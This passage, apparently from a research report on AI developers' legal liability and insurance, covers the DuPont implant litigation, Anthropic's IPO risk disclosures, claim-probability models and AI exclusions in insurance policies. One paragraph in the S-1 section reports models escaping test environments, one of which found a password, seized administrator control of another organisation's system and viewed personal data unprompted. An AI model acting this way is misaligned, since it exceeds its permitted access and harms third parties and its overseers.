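DuPont won every suit that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost the company more than $40 million. Its total revenue from jaw implants had been a few thousand dollars. The common law already protected suppliers of general-purpose materials when another company designed the finished product, but DuPont still had to pay to prove that this protection applied. In a 1993 letter that Galasso and Luo reprint, DuPont complained of "unpredictable and excessive costs." It stopped selling materials for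 permanent implants of any kind, and several other large suppliers also left the market.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) finds that a rise in liability risk for suppliers of implant materials greatly reduced innovation in medical implants but had no significant effect on patents for the materials. In their 2019 draft, Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with those for other medical devices before and after 1990, leaving out jaw and breast implants, where most of the litigation was. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to patents for the other devices.

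Implant patents could also have fallen because frightened patients wanted fewer implants. American and foreign implant makers sold to many of the same patients, but the foreign companies could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Patents fell more at the American companies, which supports the explanation that those companies could not get materials.

The draft also contains a simple model of the supplier's choice. Suppose the most each customer would pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between nothing and $1, and the material costs nothing to make. Without liability, the supplier earns most by charging 50 cents and selling to half the customers. If each unit adds 50 cents of expected liability, the best price is 75 cents and a quarter of customers buy. At $1 of liability per unit, no price is profitable and the supplier leaves the market. A supplier that earns most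 of its money elsewhere, as DuPont did, loses very little by leaving.

Congress responded in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or producing the implant. Implant patents recovered relative to other device patents, but only gradually, four to five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo treat this as illustrative evidence and do not estimate the Act's effect. DuPont's long litigation was also ending around the same time, which could have reassured suppliers even without a new law.

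They suggest that AI could follow the same pattern, because its harms are hard to predict and many companies building new products are small enough to go bankrupt. Suppose a start-up uses a large developer's model to build a therapy chatbot, then goes bankrupt after several families sue. The families might then seek compensation from the developer, which could respond by forbidding all its customers to build therapy products, including start-ups that had harmed nobody.

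The comparison is imperfect because a model produces the words that a therapy chatbot's users read, whereas DuPont's material did not determine how a jaw joint worked. A court or legislature would find it harder to treat the AI developer as having no part in the design, so an exemption like the 1998 Act's might not cover the developer. Implant makers also struggled to find other materials, while a start-up can download a model with published weights and keep running it even if the developer later changes its policy. And some AI developers depend on selling model access to other businesses, so they could afford to leave a few risky markets but not to stop selling to businesses altogether.

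### How many changes of rule researchers have measured

*Riegel* is the only change in liability doctrine here for which researchers have compared companies' protected products with similar unprotected ones over many years. The comparison suggests that the yearly chance of mass litigation over a risky device fell by about 3 percentage points, and that the chance of a new product perhaps rose by 4 points. The 1998 Act also changed the rule, but the only evidence on its effect is a recovery that began years later. The fall in implant patents before the Act is better measured, but it followed a wave of lawsuits under existing law.

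Only the share price result for *Altria v. Good* is both in the expected direction and free of an obvious competing explanation. If investors had thought the company had an even chance of losing, the 9% fall in its share price implies that the full cost of the ruling was about 18% of Altria's value. Altria earned most of its money from cigarettes, so the figure is a poor guide to a developer that also sells advertising or cloud computing. No study cited here reliably estimates how much a change in liability doctrine lowered share prices across a whole industry.

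## How exposed different developers are, and how the questions combine

The same ruling can add billions of dollars to one developer's expected liability and almost nothing to another's, depending largely on who uses its models and for what. Four kinds of developer cover most of the range:

- A consumer chatbot firm runs its own app for the public, as Character.AI does.
- A business-software supplier sells models and tools to other companies. Anthropic earns most of its revenue this way.
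- An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, as DeepSeek does.
- A diversified platform builds models alongside a much larger business, as Alphabet and Microsoft do.

Many companies belong to more than one group. Meta, for instance, has published model weights and also runs a chatbot and several social networks.

The table rates exposure relative to the size of each developer's AI business. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

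| Question | Consumer chatbot firm | Business-software supplier | Open-weight developer | Diversified platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is training fair use? | High: it has already copied the works | High: it did the same, and may have promised to cover customers' legal costs | High: it did the same, and can't recall weights that people have downloaded | High: it did the same, and also retrieves news for search answers |
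| Does Section 230 cover output? | Medium: it could block many claims, but probably not over new text | Low: office work leads to few libel or injury claims | Low: it may not provide an online service when users run the model themselves | High: its search summaries reword other people's statements |
| Does the First Amendment protect output? | High: many claims concern conversations | Low: most disputes concern contracts and lost money | Medium: publishing weights may itself count as speech | Medium: it faces claims over features as well as words |
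| Is a model a product? | High: families sue over injuries to its users | Medium: it could be liable as a component maker, but most losses are financial | Medium: it can't easily call itself a service, but users can alter the model | High: it runs consumer apps and supplies models to others |
| Who pays for agents' acts? | Medium: its agents mostly browse and shop for one person | High: its agents work inside companies' computer systems | Medium: someone else runs the agent, but the developer can't switch it off | High: its agents can reach email, browsers and cloud accounts |
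| Is it liable for users' copyright infringement? | Low: *Cox* requires intent | Low: few business customers want copies of songs or films | Low: users make the copies on their own computers | Low to medium: its image and video tools attract such requests |
| Will Congress preempt state claims? | High: most injury claims against it arise under state law | Medium: contract claims would probably survive | Medium: a federal law might not cover models that users have changed | High: it faces state claims over several products |

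Fair use is the only question on which all four developers' exposure is rated high. The consumer firm and the platform are the most exposed on the questions about output, because the public reads what their models generate.

A business-software supplier is less exposed to injury claims. Anthropic, for example, sells a version of Claude for financial advisers and emphasises that people must still review and approve investment recommendations (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). If a client lost money on bad advice from Claude, she would probably sue the adviser who approved it. Product liability law would give her little help against Anthropic, since it excludes most purely financial losses.

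Contracts can shift a customer's liability back to the supplier of the model. Suppose 2,000 business customers each lose a $500,000 copyright claim over text the model generated. The supplier would owe $1 billion if it had agreed to cover their losses without limit, or $200 million if it had capped coverage at $100,000 per customer.

Open-weight developers give up control over their models, which helps them in some suits and hurts them in others. They never see the conversations that might have warned them about a suicidal user, so a claimant will find it harder to show that they ignored a particular danger. But they can't add a safeguard to copies that people have already downloaded. If a user removes the safeguards and someone gets hurt, the developer can argue that the user changed the product. The claimant will answer that the developer could have foreseen the change, since people often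 remove safeguards from published models.

Diversified platforms may owe the largest sums but be harmed least by them. A $10 billion loss would bankrupt many start-ups but is well under 1% of Alphabet's value. One legal question can also affect two of a platform's businesses. For example, a broad ruling against Section 230 would affect Meta's chatbot, and Facebook and Instagram much more.

### What Anthropic tells investors

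A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is the most detailed public account of legal risk by a company that mainly develops AI models.

The relevant part of Anthropic's IPO filing is the risk factors, a list of what could harm the company and its shareholders. They take up nearly a third of the 335-page filing (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 2026). At 69,800 words, they are more than four times as long as Meta's were when it went public, according to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But the same chart puts the quantum computing company Quantinuum's at 50,400 words, so the length may be due as much to current drafting habits as to AI.

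Anthropic writes that how some copyright doctrines apply to AI training "has not been authoritatively resolved" by courts in the United States or elsewhere. It also states a good-faith belief in its fair use position (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). Anthropic filed the S-1 four weeks after the Third Circuit decided *ROSS*, so its lawyers evidently did not think *ROSS* had settled the question for generative models. The statement would also help Anthropic argue that any infringement was not wilful.

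In the same passage, Anthropic lists a second unsettled question, which is how to interpret open-source licences when a developer trains on the code they cover. These licences let anyone use a program's source code on conditions such as crediting its authors. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, but a programmer could argue that it does not excuse a breach of contract. Developers of coding models could therefore win on fair use and still face claims over licence terms.

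Anthropic expects that people might sue it for negligence, defective products, failure to warn and breaches of consumer protection law. Almazora reports that the company ties these claims to harm from its models' outputs, autonomous agents and customers' use of its technology. Anthropic also says it is an open question whether AI systems are products or services, and that the answer could affect how much the company owes.

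The question about agents could arise without any customer being involved, as one disclosure shows. Four models broke out of their testing environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An error during cybersecurity testing with an outside partner had left the environment connected to the internet. In one case, an early version of a model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system and viewed someone's personal data, all without being told to. A negligence claim would depend on who made the connection error and how, but a rule making developers liable for unintended actions even when they were careful would affect the whole industry.

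Anthropic warns that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm that AI incidents could cause (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). One insurer or even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). That warning is more about the size of a possible accident than about any change in the law. Sellers (2026) provides more direct evidence on legal risk in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reporting that insurance did not fully pay for the $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement and that Anthropic has given some indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses) without a cap.

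These warnings show which questions Anthropic's lawyers think could matter, but not how likely a bad answer is. Investors can sue a company if its registration statement leaves out an important fact, so lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of and no reason to rank them. Mowshowitz (2026), who read the document closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate but thought some parts deserved attention. The lawyers must also avoid conceding anything that a claimant could quote in court, and calling the product question open lets them disclose the risk without conceding the point.

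Accounting rules require a US company to record a cost when it will probably lose a lawsuit and can estimate the amount, and to disclose a loss that is reasonably possible. These thresholds give investors a rough idea of how likely a loss is, but companies often say they can't yet estimate its size.

Other developers have disclosed little that can be compared with Anthropic's filing. OpenAI submitted its S-1 confidentially in June 2026 and had not decided when to list its shares, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, so investors can't read it yet. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta warn of lawsuits over AI in their annual reports, again without probabilities, but those warnings appear among the many other risks a very large company faces, including competition law and privacy.

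### Why an injury claim needs two answers

A family that sues over a chatbot's answers has to win at least two legal arguments in the same case. The federal defences, Section 230 and the First Amendment, must fail. The court must also find that the developer breached a duty of care or sold a defective product. If the developer wins on either point, it owes nothing:

P(developer pays) = P(defences fail) × P(breach or defect, given that the defences fail)

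As an illustration, suppose a developer faces $1 billion in injury claims that all depend on these two questions, and the families can prove causation. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance the defences fail and a 50% chance courts find a breach or defect. If the two answers are independent, the developer has a 35% chance (0.7 × 0.5) of having to pay, and its expected liability is $350 million.

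The answers are probably linked, because both depend on whether a court attributes the harm to design or content. Leaving out an age check is a design decision, which the federal defences do little to protect and which fits easily into product liability law. A complaint about one cruel sentence concerns content, so the developer has a better free-speech defence and can rely on the mushroom-guide case, in which the publisher owed its readers no duty.

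Suppose there is an even chance that courts treat the harm as a matter of design. If they do, the defences fail 95% of the time and courts find a breach or defect 80% of the time. If courts treat it as a matter of content, the figures are 45% and 20%. The overall chances are still 70% and 50%, but the probabilities of the different combinations change.

| Outcome | Independent answers | Correlated answers |
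|---|---|---|
| Defences fail, and courts find a breach or defect | 35% | 42.5% |
| Defences fail, but courts find no breach or defect | 35% | 27.5% |
| Defences succeed, though there was a breach or defect | 15% | 7.5% |
| Developer wins on both | 15% | 22.5% |
| **Expected liability** | **$350 million** | **$425 million** |

Correlation adds $75 million, or about a fifth, because it makes the developer more likely to lose on both questions, which is the only outcome that costs it money. The chance of losing on each question stays the same.

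Correlation also makes each ruling more informative. If the Supreme Court held that the defences fail, expected liability would rise from $350 million to $500 million in the independent case. In the correlated case it would rise from $425 million to $607 million, because the ruling would also be evidence that courts treat the harm as a matter of design. A ruling on the design-or-content question alone would have a larger effect, raising expected liability to $760 million or lowering it to $90 million.

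A developer's chance of having to pay also depends on the mix of complaints it faces. The probability is 69% if it mostly faces claims about missing age checks, which courts treat as design 90% of the time, and 16% if it mostly faces claims about the wording of answers, which courts treat as design 10% of the time.

The correlation could also be negative, as in *Bouck v. Meta*, where the argument that got the investors past Section 230 caused the rest of their case to fail. If families often face the same problem, the chance that a developer pays will be below the 35% expected if the two questions were independent. With separate chances of 70% and 50%, the combined chance can be anywhere from 20% to 50%, so an analyst who knows both probabilities exactly, but not how they are related, could be wrong about expected liability by a factor of two and a half.

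The factor model therefore needs a single term for the two questions, b × F₁ × F₂, where F₁ and F₂ are the answers on the federal defences and on breach or defect. The developer bears a cost only when both answers go against it, and adding separate effects would count a cost even when only one did. A developer's exposure to Section 230 then depends on the answer about breach or defect. If courts decided that developers owe users no duty and that models aren't products, whether Section 230 covers generated text would no longer matter to these claims.

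### Adding fair use and preemption

The fair use question is largely separate from the others. Authors and publishers bring those claims under federal copyright law, Section 230 does not apply to them, and their outcome does not depend on whether a chatbot is a defective product. If the same developer also has a 30% chance of losing $1 billion on fair use, its total expected liability is $725 million. It has about a 13% chance of losing both sums and a 40% chance of losing neither.

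Copyright and injury claims are linked in at least one way. The argument that a model writes new text helps a developer on copyright but hurts it on Section 230, so a favourable copyright ruling could slightly weaken its defence against injury claims. That would reduce the risk of losing on both, although the same argument might strengthen a First Amendment defence.

Preemption affects the injury claims as a group but not the copyright claims. If there were a 10% chance, independent of what courts decide, that Congress would remove all the injury claims, expected liability on them would fall from $425 million to about $383 million. Under *Landgraf*, such a law would normally have little effect on claims over conversations that have already happened.

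### Share prices after AI rulings

An event study could test whether investors think these questions affect all AI developers, but the two leading companies that mainly develop AI models were not publicly traded when courts issued the first important rulings.

| Ruling | Listed AI developers at the time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, May 2025 | Alphabet, whose subsidiary Google was a defendant | It was an early ruling by one trial judge |
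| *Bartz*, June 2025 | Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but not Anthropic | One opinion contained good news on training and bad news on piracy |
| *Kadrey*, June 2025 | The same three, including the defendant, Meta | It came two days after *Bartz* |
| *ROSS* on appeal, September 2026 | The same three and SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok | The court treated generative AI separately |

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026), so its share price could not have reacted to *Bartz* or *ROSS*. OpenAI was also private on both dates. SpaceX went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By the *ROSS* appeal it had fewer than 90 days of trading, too few for the usual estimate of how a share moves with the market.

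The listed platforms have long price histories, but a single copyright ruling has a very small effect relative to their value. Suppose *Kadrey* reduced the chance that Meta would eventually lose on fair use by ten percentage points, and that losing would cost it $15 billion, the normal maximum award for 500,000 works. The ruling should then have raised Meta's value by $1.5 billion, or roughly 0.1%, which is less than its shares move on almost any day. The market was also rising that week on news of a ceasefire between Israel and Iran.

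Owners of private developers are no easier to study. Amazon and Alphabet both held stakes in Anthropic when it agreed to pay $1.5 billion in *Bartz*, but a 15% share of that payment would be $225 million, about 0.01% of the value of a $2 trillion company.

Prediction markets offered another way to track Anthropic's value before it was listed. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that its value fell by about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue. A researcher could check for similar market prices around the *ROSS* decision, though with few traders they might take days to react to a legal ruling.

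Now that Anthropic is listed, researchers can study how its share price reacts to future rulings, although its short trading history makes this harder. The shares closed on their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offering price, although US indexes had fallen to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That rise is weak evidence about legal risk, since newly listed shares often jump. By 4 December the shares had traded for only 11 days, and they will not reach the usual minimum of 120 days for estimating a beta until about May 2027. If Judge Stein rules on fair use before then, a researcher could simply subtract the market's return from Anthropic's, as Dahiya and Yermack did for tobacco.

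Anthropic's size is a more lasting problem. If its shares typically vary by 3% a day, an abnormal return has to reach about 5.9% to be statistically significant. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is $88 billion, almost 60 times the *Bartz* settlement. A ruling might cost that much if it forced Anthropic to withdraw its models or pay royalties on all future sales. Damages for past copying probably wouldn't reach that amount unless courts awarded large sums for millions of works.

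Researchers may learn more from the shares of copyright owners. Suppose a ruling transfers $500 million from a developer worth $1.5 trillion to a newspaper publisher worth $10 billion. The developer's shares should fall by 0.03%, too little to detect, while the publisher's should rise by 5%. If several publishers' shares rose together when a court rejected one developer's fair use defence, that would be evidence that investors expected other developers to pay too. This test wouldn't work for injury claims, because they are brought by families rather than listed companies.

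## How insurers treat losses that arrive together

When an insurer covers several AI developers, the same open legal questions affect every policy, and as the pooling formula implies, selling more of those policies won't reduce the risk per policy. Hurricanes also hit many customers at once, but a legal change can increase what an insurer owes on policies it sold years earlier. Suppose an insurer charges a developer $12 million to cover injuries that happen in 2026. If a court expands liability in 2029, people who were hurt in 2026 and haven't yet sued can rely on the new rule, but the insurer can't raise the premium it charged for 2026.

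Past claims are also little help in predicting losses under a new legal rule. An insurer can estimate next year's car crashes from last year's because the causes of crashes change slowly. But twenty years of claims under an old rule show how often people get hurt, not how often they would win a lawsuit under a rule that no court has adopted yet.

### Sharing a risk that nobody can pool away

On Danzon's account, sociolegal risk grows with the number of years in which victims can still claim, so an insurer should want to shorten that period. In *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis* (1987), the law professor Kenneth Abraham stresses unpredictability instead. Insurers can cope with liability that expands slowly and steadily, because they can raise premiums to match. They struggle when courts create liability that nobody can estimate in advance, such as a duty to warn of dangers that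 were unknowable when the product was made. Courts also reinterpret insurance policies, so an insurer may misjudge both what its customer owes and what its own policy covers.

The economist Neil Doherty, partly in work with Georges Dionne, proposed contracts that separate the part of such a risk that pooling can remove from the part it can't. Suppose five developers each expect $10 million in losses from their own accidents, and an adverse ruling would cost each of them another $30 million. They could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Each pays $10 million at the start and agrees to pay $30 million more if the ruling goes against them. The mutual protects each member if its own accidents cost more than expected, but the members still bear the legal risk.

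Doctors formed mutuals when malpractice cover became scarce. According to Priest's *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis*, Danzon found that small mutual groups insured 40% of hospital physicians. But Priest explains this differently, saying that low-risk doctors left pools in which they were paying for high-risk ones.

### The crisis of 1985 and 1986

In 1985 and 1986, American liability premiums rose steeply, and some customers could not buy cover at any price. Abraham lists nurse-midwives, day-care centres and bars among them. The city of Hartford's cover fell from $31 million to $4 million.

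Priest blames the expansion of liability law. As courts held companies liable for more injuries, the difference between high-risk and low-risk customers in the same pool grew. Suppose three companies expect claims of $3 million, $4 million and $5 million, and each will pay up to 50% more than its expected claims for insurance. All three buy if the insurer charges the average, $4 million. If their expected claims become $1 million, $2 million and $9 million, the average is still $4 million, but the first two companies would rather insure themselves. The insurer is left with only the third and has to charge it $9 million.

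Priest points out that injury rates had been falling while insurers withdrew, so more accidents can't explain the crisis. In a survey of the 500 largest US corporations, a quarter had withdrawn products or services because of liability. That fits an expansion of liability, but it doesn't show that insurers left because risks within each pool were unequal. The theory also doesn't easily explain the timing. Courts had been expanding liability since the 1960s, so pools should have shrunk gradually instead of failing within about two years.

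The economist Ralph Winter explained the timing of price increases through insurers' capital. An insurer's capital limits how much cover it can safely sell, and raising new capital quickly is expensive. If an insurer can sell cover worth $2 in premiums for each $1 of capital, losing $100 million of capital forces it to cut those sales by $200 million. Prices then rise until profits rebuild the capital.

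Abraham's account supports part of this. European reinsurers, which insure insurers, cut their American cover at the end of 1984, just before prices jumped. Falling interest rates mattered less. Insurers had relied on investment income to keep premiums low, but Abraham estimates that losing it could explain a premium increase of at most about 50%, even for cover that takes years to pay out. A cartel is also unlikely, because prices had been flat for years and cartels don't usually refuse to sell.

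In 1994, Winter tested the capital theory on several decades of US data. Prices were generally higher when insurers had less capital, but this pattern did not hold in the 1980s. He suggested that this was because his measure of capital left out reinsurance. That is plausible, but the theory then fits the 1980s crisis, the most famous one, only with an adjustment made afterwards.

The two explanations also overlap, since Abraham thinks the reinsurers left partly because American liability law worried them. Before adjusting for inflation, insured losses on commercial liability rose by 130% between 1979 and 1984, while the economy grew by about 50%. The law probably explains much of why premiums had to rise eventually, and capital better explains why they rose suddenly. Abraham attributes the rest of the increase to an extra charge for unpredictability, but concedes that nobody can verify this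 without knowing what the insurers were thinking.

By early 1987 midwives and day-care centres were finding cover again, as the capital theory predicts. Priest replied that insurance had become cheaper and easier to get partly because risky activities had stopped, and that cities had not put back the diving boards they had removed. Many states had also limited injury suits in 1986, so it is hard to attribute the recovery to capital alone.

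If both accounts are partly right, a ruling against AI developers could raise their premiums by more than it raises their expected claims, because their insurers would have less capital just when they needed more to back each policy.

### How policies return the risk to the developer

Insurers responded to the crisis by changing what they sold, most importantly by moving from occurrence cover to claims-made cover. An occurrence policy pays for injuries that happen during the policy period, even if the victim sues ten years later. A claims-made policy pays only for claims made during the policy period, and it often excludes losses from before a set "retroactive date".

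Developer A from the first section illustrates the effect. A ruling that raises the number of successful claims against it from 50 to 200 raises its expected liability from $10 million to $40 million. Suppose the ruling comes after the injuries but before anyone sues.

| Policy | Extra cost to the developer | Extra cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence cover with no limit | $0 | $30 million |
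| The same, with a $50,000 deductible per claim | $7.5 million | $22.5 million |
| The same, with a $25 million limit | $15 million | $15 million |
| Claims-made cover, repriced after the ruling | $30 million in premiums | $0 |
| Policy that excludes AI claims | $30 million | $0 |

A deductible is the part of each claim that the customer pays. It keeps small claims away from the insurer, but it also leaves the developer with some of the legal risk. If a legal change raises the number of claims from 50 to 200, the developer pays the deductible on all 200.

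If a ruling arrives in the middle of the policy year, claims-made cover still protects the developer against claims made before the year ends. After that, the insurer can raise the premium, add an exclusion or decline to renew. If the developer then moves to a new insurer that sets a recent retroactive date, the developer may have no cover for injuries that happened before that date.

Shorter contracts do the same for future injuries. If the developer had fixed its premium for five years and the ruling came with three years left, its insurer would bear an extra $90 million for similar injuries over those three years. With annual policies, the developer would start paying more at the next renewal.

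Abraham reports serious opposition when insurers tried to introduce claims-made cover for general commercial liability, so Priest's description of it as universal by 1987 seems too strong. Claims-made cover is now normal for professional and cyber policies, while most general liability policies still cover occurrences. A developer can therefore have long-term protection for bodily injury but only one year's protection for a customer's financial loss, unless an exclusion removes the bodily injury cover.

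### The AI exclusions

Most liability policies written before 2026 did not mention AI, and insurers generally paid AI claims because the policies did not exclude them. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). CSIS cites an industry estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent.

Insurers have begun to remove cover for AI losses. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. Berkley's exclusion covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's lawyer could end the defendant's cover just by alleging in the complaint that the defendant used AI. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion, as AI Central's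 *The coverage gap* reports, so its filing shows only that it wanted the option to stop paying AI claims.

In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms most US general liability insurers build on, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of them:

- CG 40 47 excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
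- CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from policies that cover a company's products and finished work.

These forms matter more to a developer than to most other businesses. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements keeps nearly all of its cover under CG 40 47. A developer would still be covered if a visitor fell down its stairs, but would have hardly any cover for claims over its models.

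It is unclear how many policies contain the exclusions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states, but these are regulatory filings, and one filing can apply to many policies or none. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026) says that more than 60 insurance groups have filed requests and that state regulators approved over 80% of them. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

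A developer can also lose cover even if its policy has no AI exclusion. CSIS reports that in February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of social media addiction claims. General liability policies usually cover accidents, and a company may struggle to show that harm from a design it chose deliberately was an accident. If claimants focus on design to get past Section 230, the developer may therefore have to pay from its own funds.

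### What developers can buy, and how they pay for the rest

Specialist insurers offer some of the missing cover, with limits that CSIS puts at $25 million to $50 million per customer. A large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for ordinary property risks. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in *Bartz*.

Specialist policies differ in how much legal risk they accept. Munich Re's aiSure pays when a model misses an agreed target for accuracy or errors, so it pays nothing if a court changes the law and the model still meets its target. Testudo, which started selling cover in January 2026, insures companies that use generative AI against lawsuits, including copyright and injury claims (Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*). It accepts legal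 risk, but its policies are claims-made, so it can change its prices every year.

Developers pay for uninsured claims from revenue or investors' money. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive can give a developer access to reinsurance and make it set money aside before a claim arrives. But the developer still bears any loss that the captive doesn't reinsure.

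Developers also pass costs to their business customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, according to CSIS, so a customer that paid $100,000 and lost $5 million would bear $4.9 million of the loss. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google agree to cover intellectual property claims against their customers. Developers have therefore taken on more of the risk from copyright, where a single ruling could affect nearly all of them.

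Anthropic needs insurance against legal change less than a start-up does, because its shareholders can spread their money across other companies and it can sell more shares. After an adverse ruling, a start-up with $20 million in the bank may fail before it can raise more.

### A common model failure and a common legal answer

Insurers who publicly explain their worries about AI mostly describe a technical failure, like the upstream mistake that Aon's Kevin Kalinich warned about. By contrast, he thought the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at a single company. Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but excludes those that could affect many customers at once.

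Insurers also point to lawsuits. CSIS cites data showing that the cumulative number of US suits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The data come from Testudo, which sells cover against such suits. The number was very small at the start, and the growth could come from wider use of AI, more harm or law more favourable to plaintiffs. It doesn't show that insurers fear a particular ruling.

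The contract terms protect insurers against the two risks to different degrees.

| Term | One faulty model causes many claims | One ruling makes many claims succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI exclusion | Protects the insurer | Protects the insurer |
| Exclusion for widespread incidents | Protects the insurer | Probably doesn't, since the injuries are separate incidents |
| Claims-made cover | Little protection if the claims arrive within the year | Lets the insurer reprice before later claims |
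| Limit per customer | Caps each loss, but not the number of customers affected | The same |

An insurer that feared only a faulty model could use Chubb's narrower exclusion. The broader exclusions suggest that insurers also worry about ordinary AI claims, perhaps partly because the law is uncertain. The reason could equally be a lack of data on how often AI causes harm. Copyright exclusions don't help show which reason applies, because general liability policies excluded most intellectual property claims long before generative AI.

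In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) expect worries about insurability to prove exaggerated. Insurers also excluded cyber losses at first, then built a separate US market now worth $16.6 billion. The comparison is encouraging for technical failures, since insurers can learn from each incident. It is less helpful for an open legal question, because insurers can learn little about how a supreme court will rule even from a thousand claims in which nobody appealed.

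### Mandates, pools and a federal backstop

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, proposes requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, and barring them from relying only on captives. Members of a mutual would have a reason to check one another's safety. As Doherty's theory suggests, the mutual would spread the cost of one member's accidents across the group, while the cost of a legal ruling that affected every member would fall back on all of them. The mutual could ensure that money was available to victims, but it couldn't reduce the ruling's cost to the industry.

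CSIS favours a federal backstop modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits and shares the cost of nuclear accidents. In one version, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would pay anything beyond that. The fund could collect from developers after a disaster, as the nuclear fund does.

This backstop would cover losses from a model failure but not from a change in the law. CSIS wants the statute to define the triggering event as a type of foundation model failure, which an official would certify. If the Supreme Court held that training is not fair use, developers could owe billions without any model having failed. Congress could write a broader trigger, but taxpayers would then be insuring companies that knowingly took a legal risk. Shavell's work suggests softening the legal change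 instead, for example by exempting past conduct. That protects developers but disadvantages people they have already harmed.

CSIS also recommends licensed auditors, an idea developed by Fathom, the group that funded the CSIS paper. Auditors could tell an insurer whether a developer tests its models properly, but they could not tell it how a court will rule.

Critics of wider insurance argue that it encourages the litigation it pays for. Claimants are more likely to sue someone who can pay, and judges may expand liability more readily if they expect an insurer to bear the cost. Abraham and Sharkey, in *The Glaring Gap in Tort Theory*, argue that liability insurance did much to shape modern injury law, and they welcome that influence. Priest agrees about the influence but thinks it did harm. If all three are right about that influence, compulsory cover could increase F_k, the chance of an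 adverse answer, as well as pay for the consequences.

Geistfeld (2026) adds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health insurance, so strict liability for AI would make customers pay twice for some of the same protection. The duplication is smaller where a health insurer can recover what it paid from the settlement, and health insurance doesn't cover a family's grief or most lost income.

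The objection that compulsory insurance would attract lawsuits applies more to small developers than to large ones. Few lawyers would hesitate to sue a company worth $1.5 trillion because it lacked insurance, so a mandate would do little to attract more suits against it. But compulsory cover would make a start-up with no assets worth suing, which would bring more litigation and also give the start-up's victims a chance of being paid.
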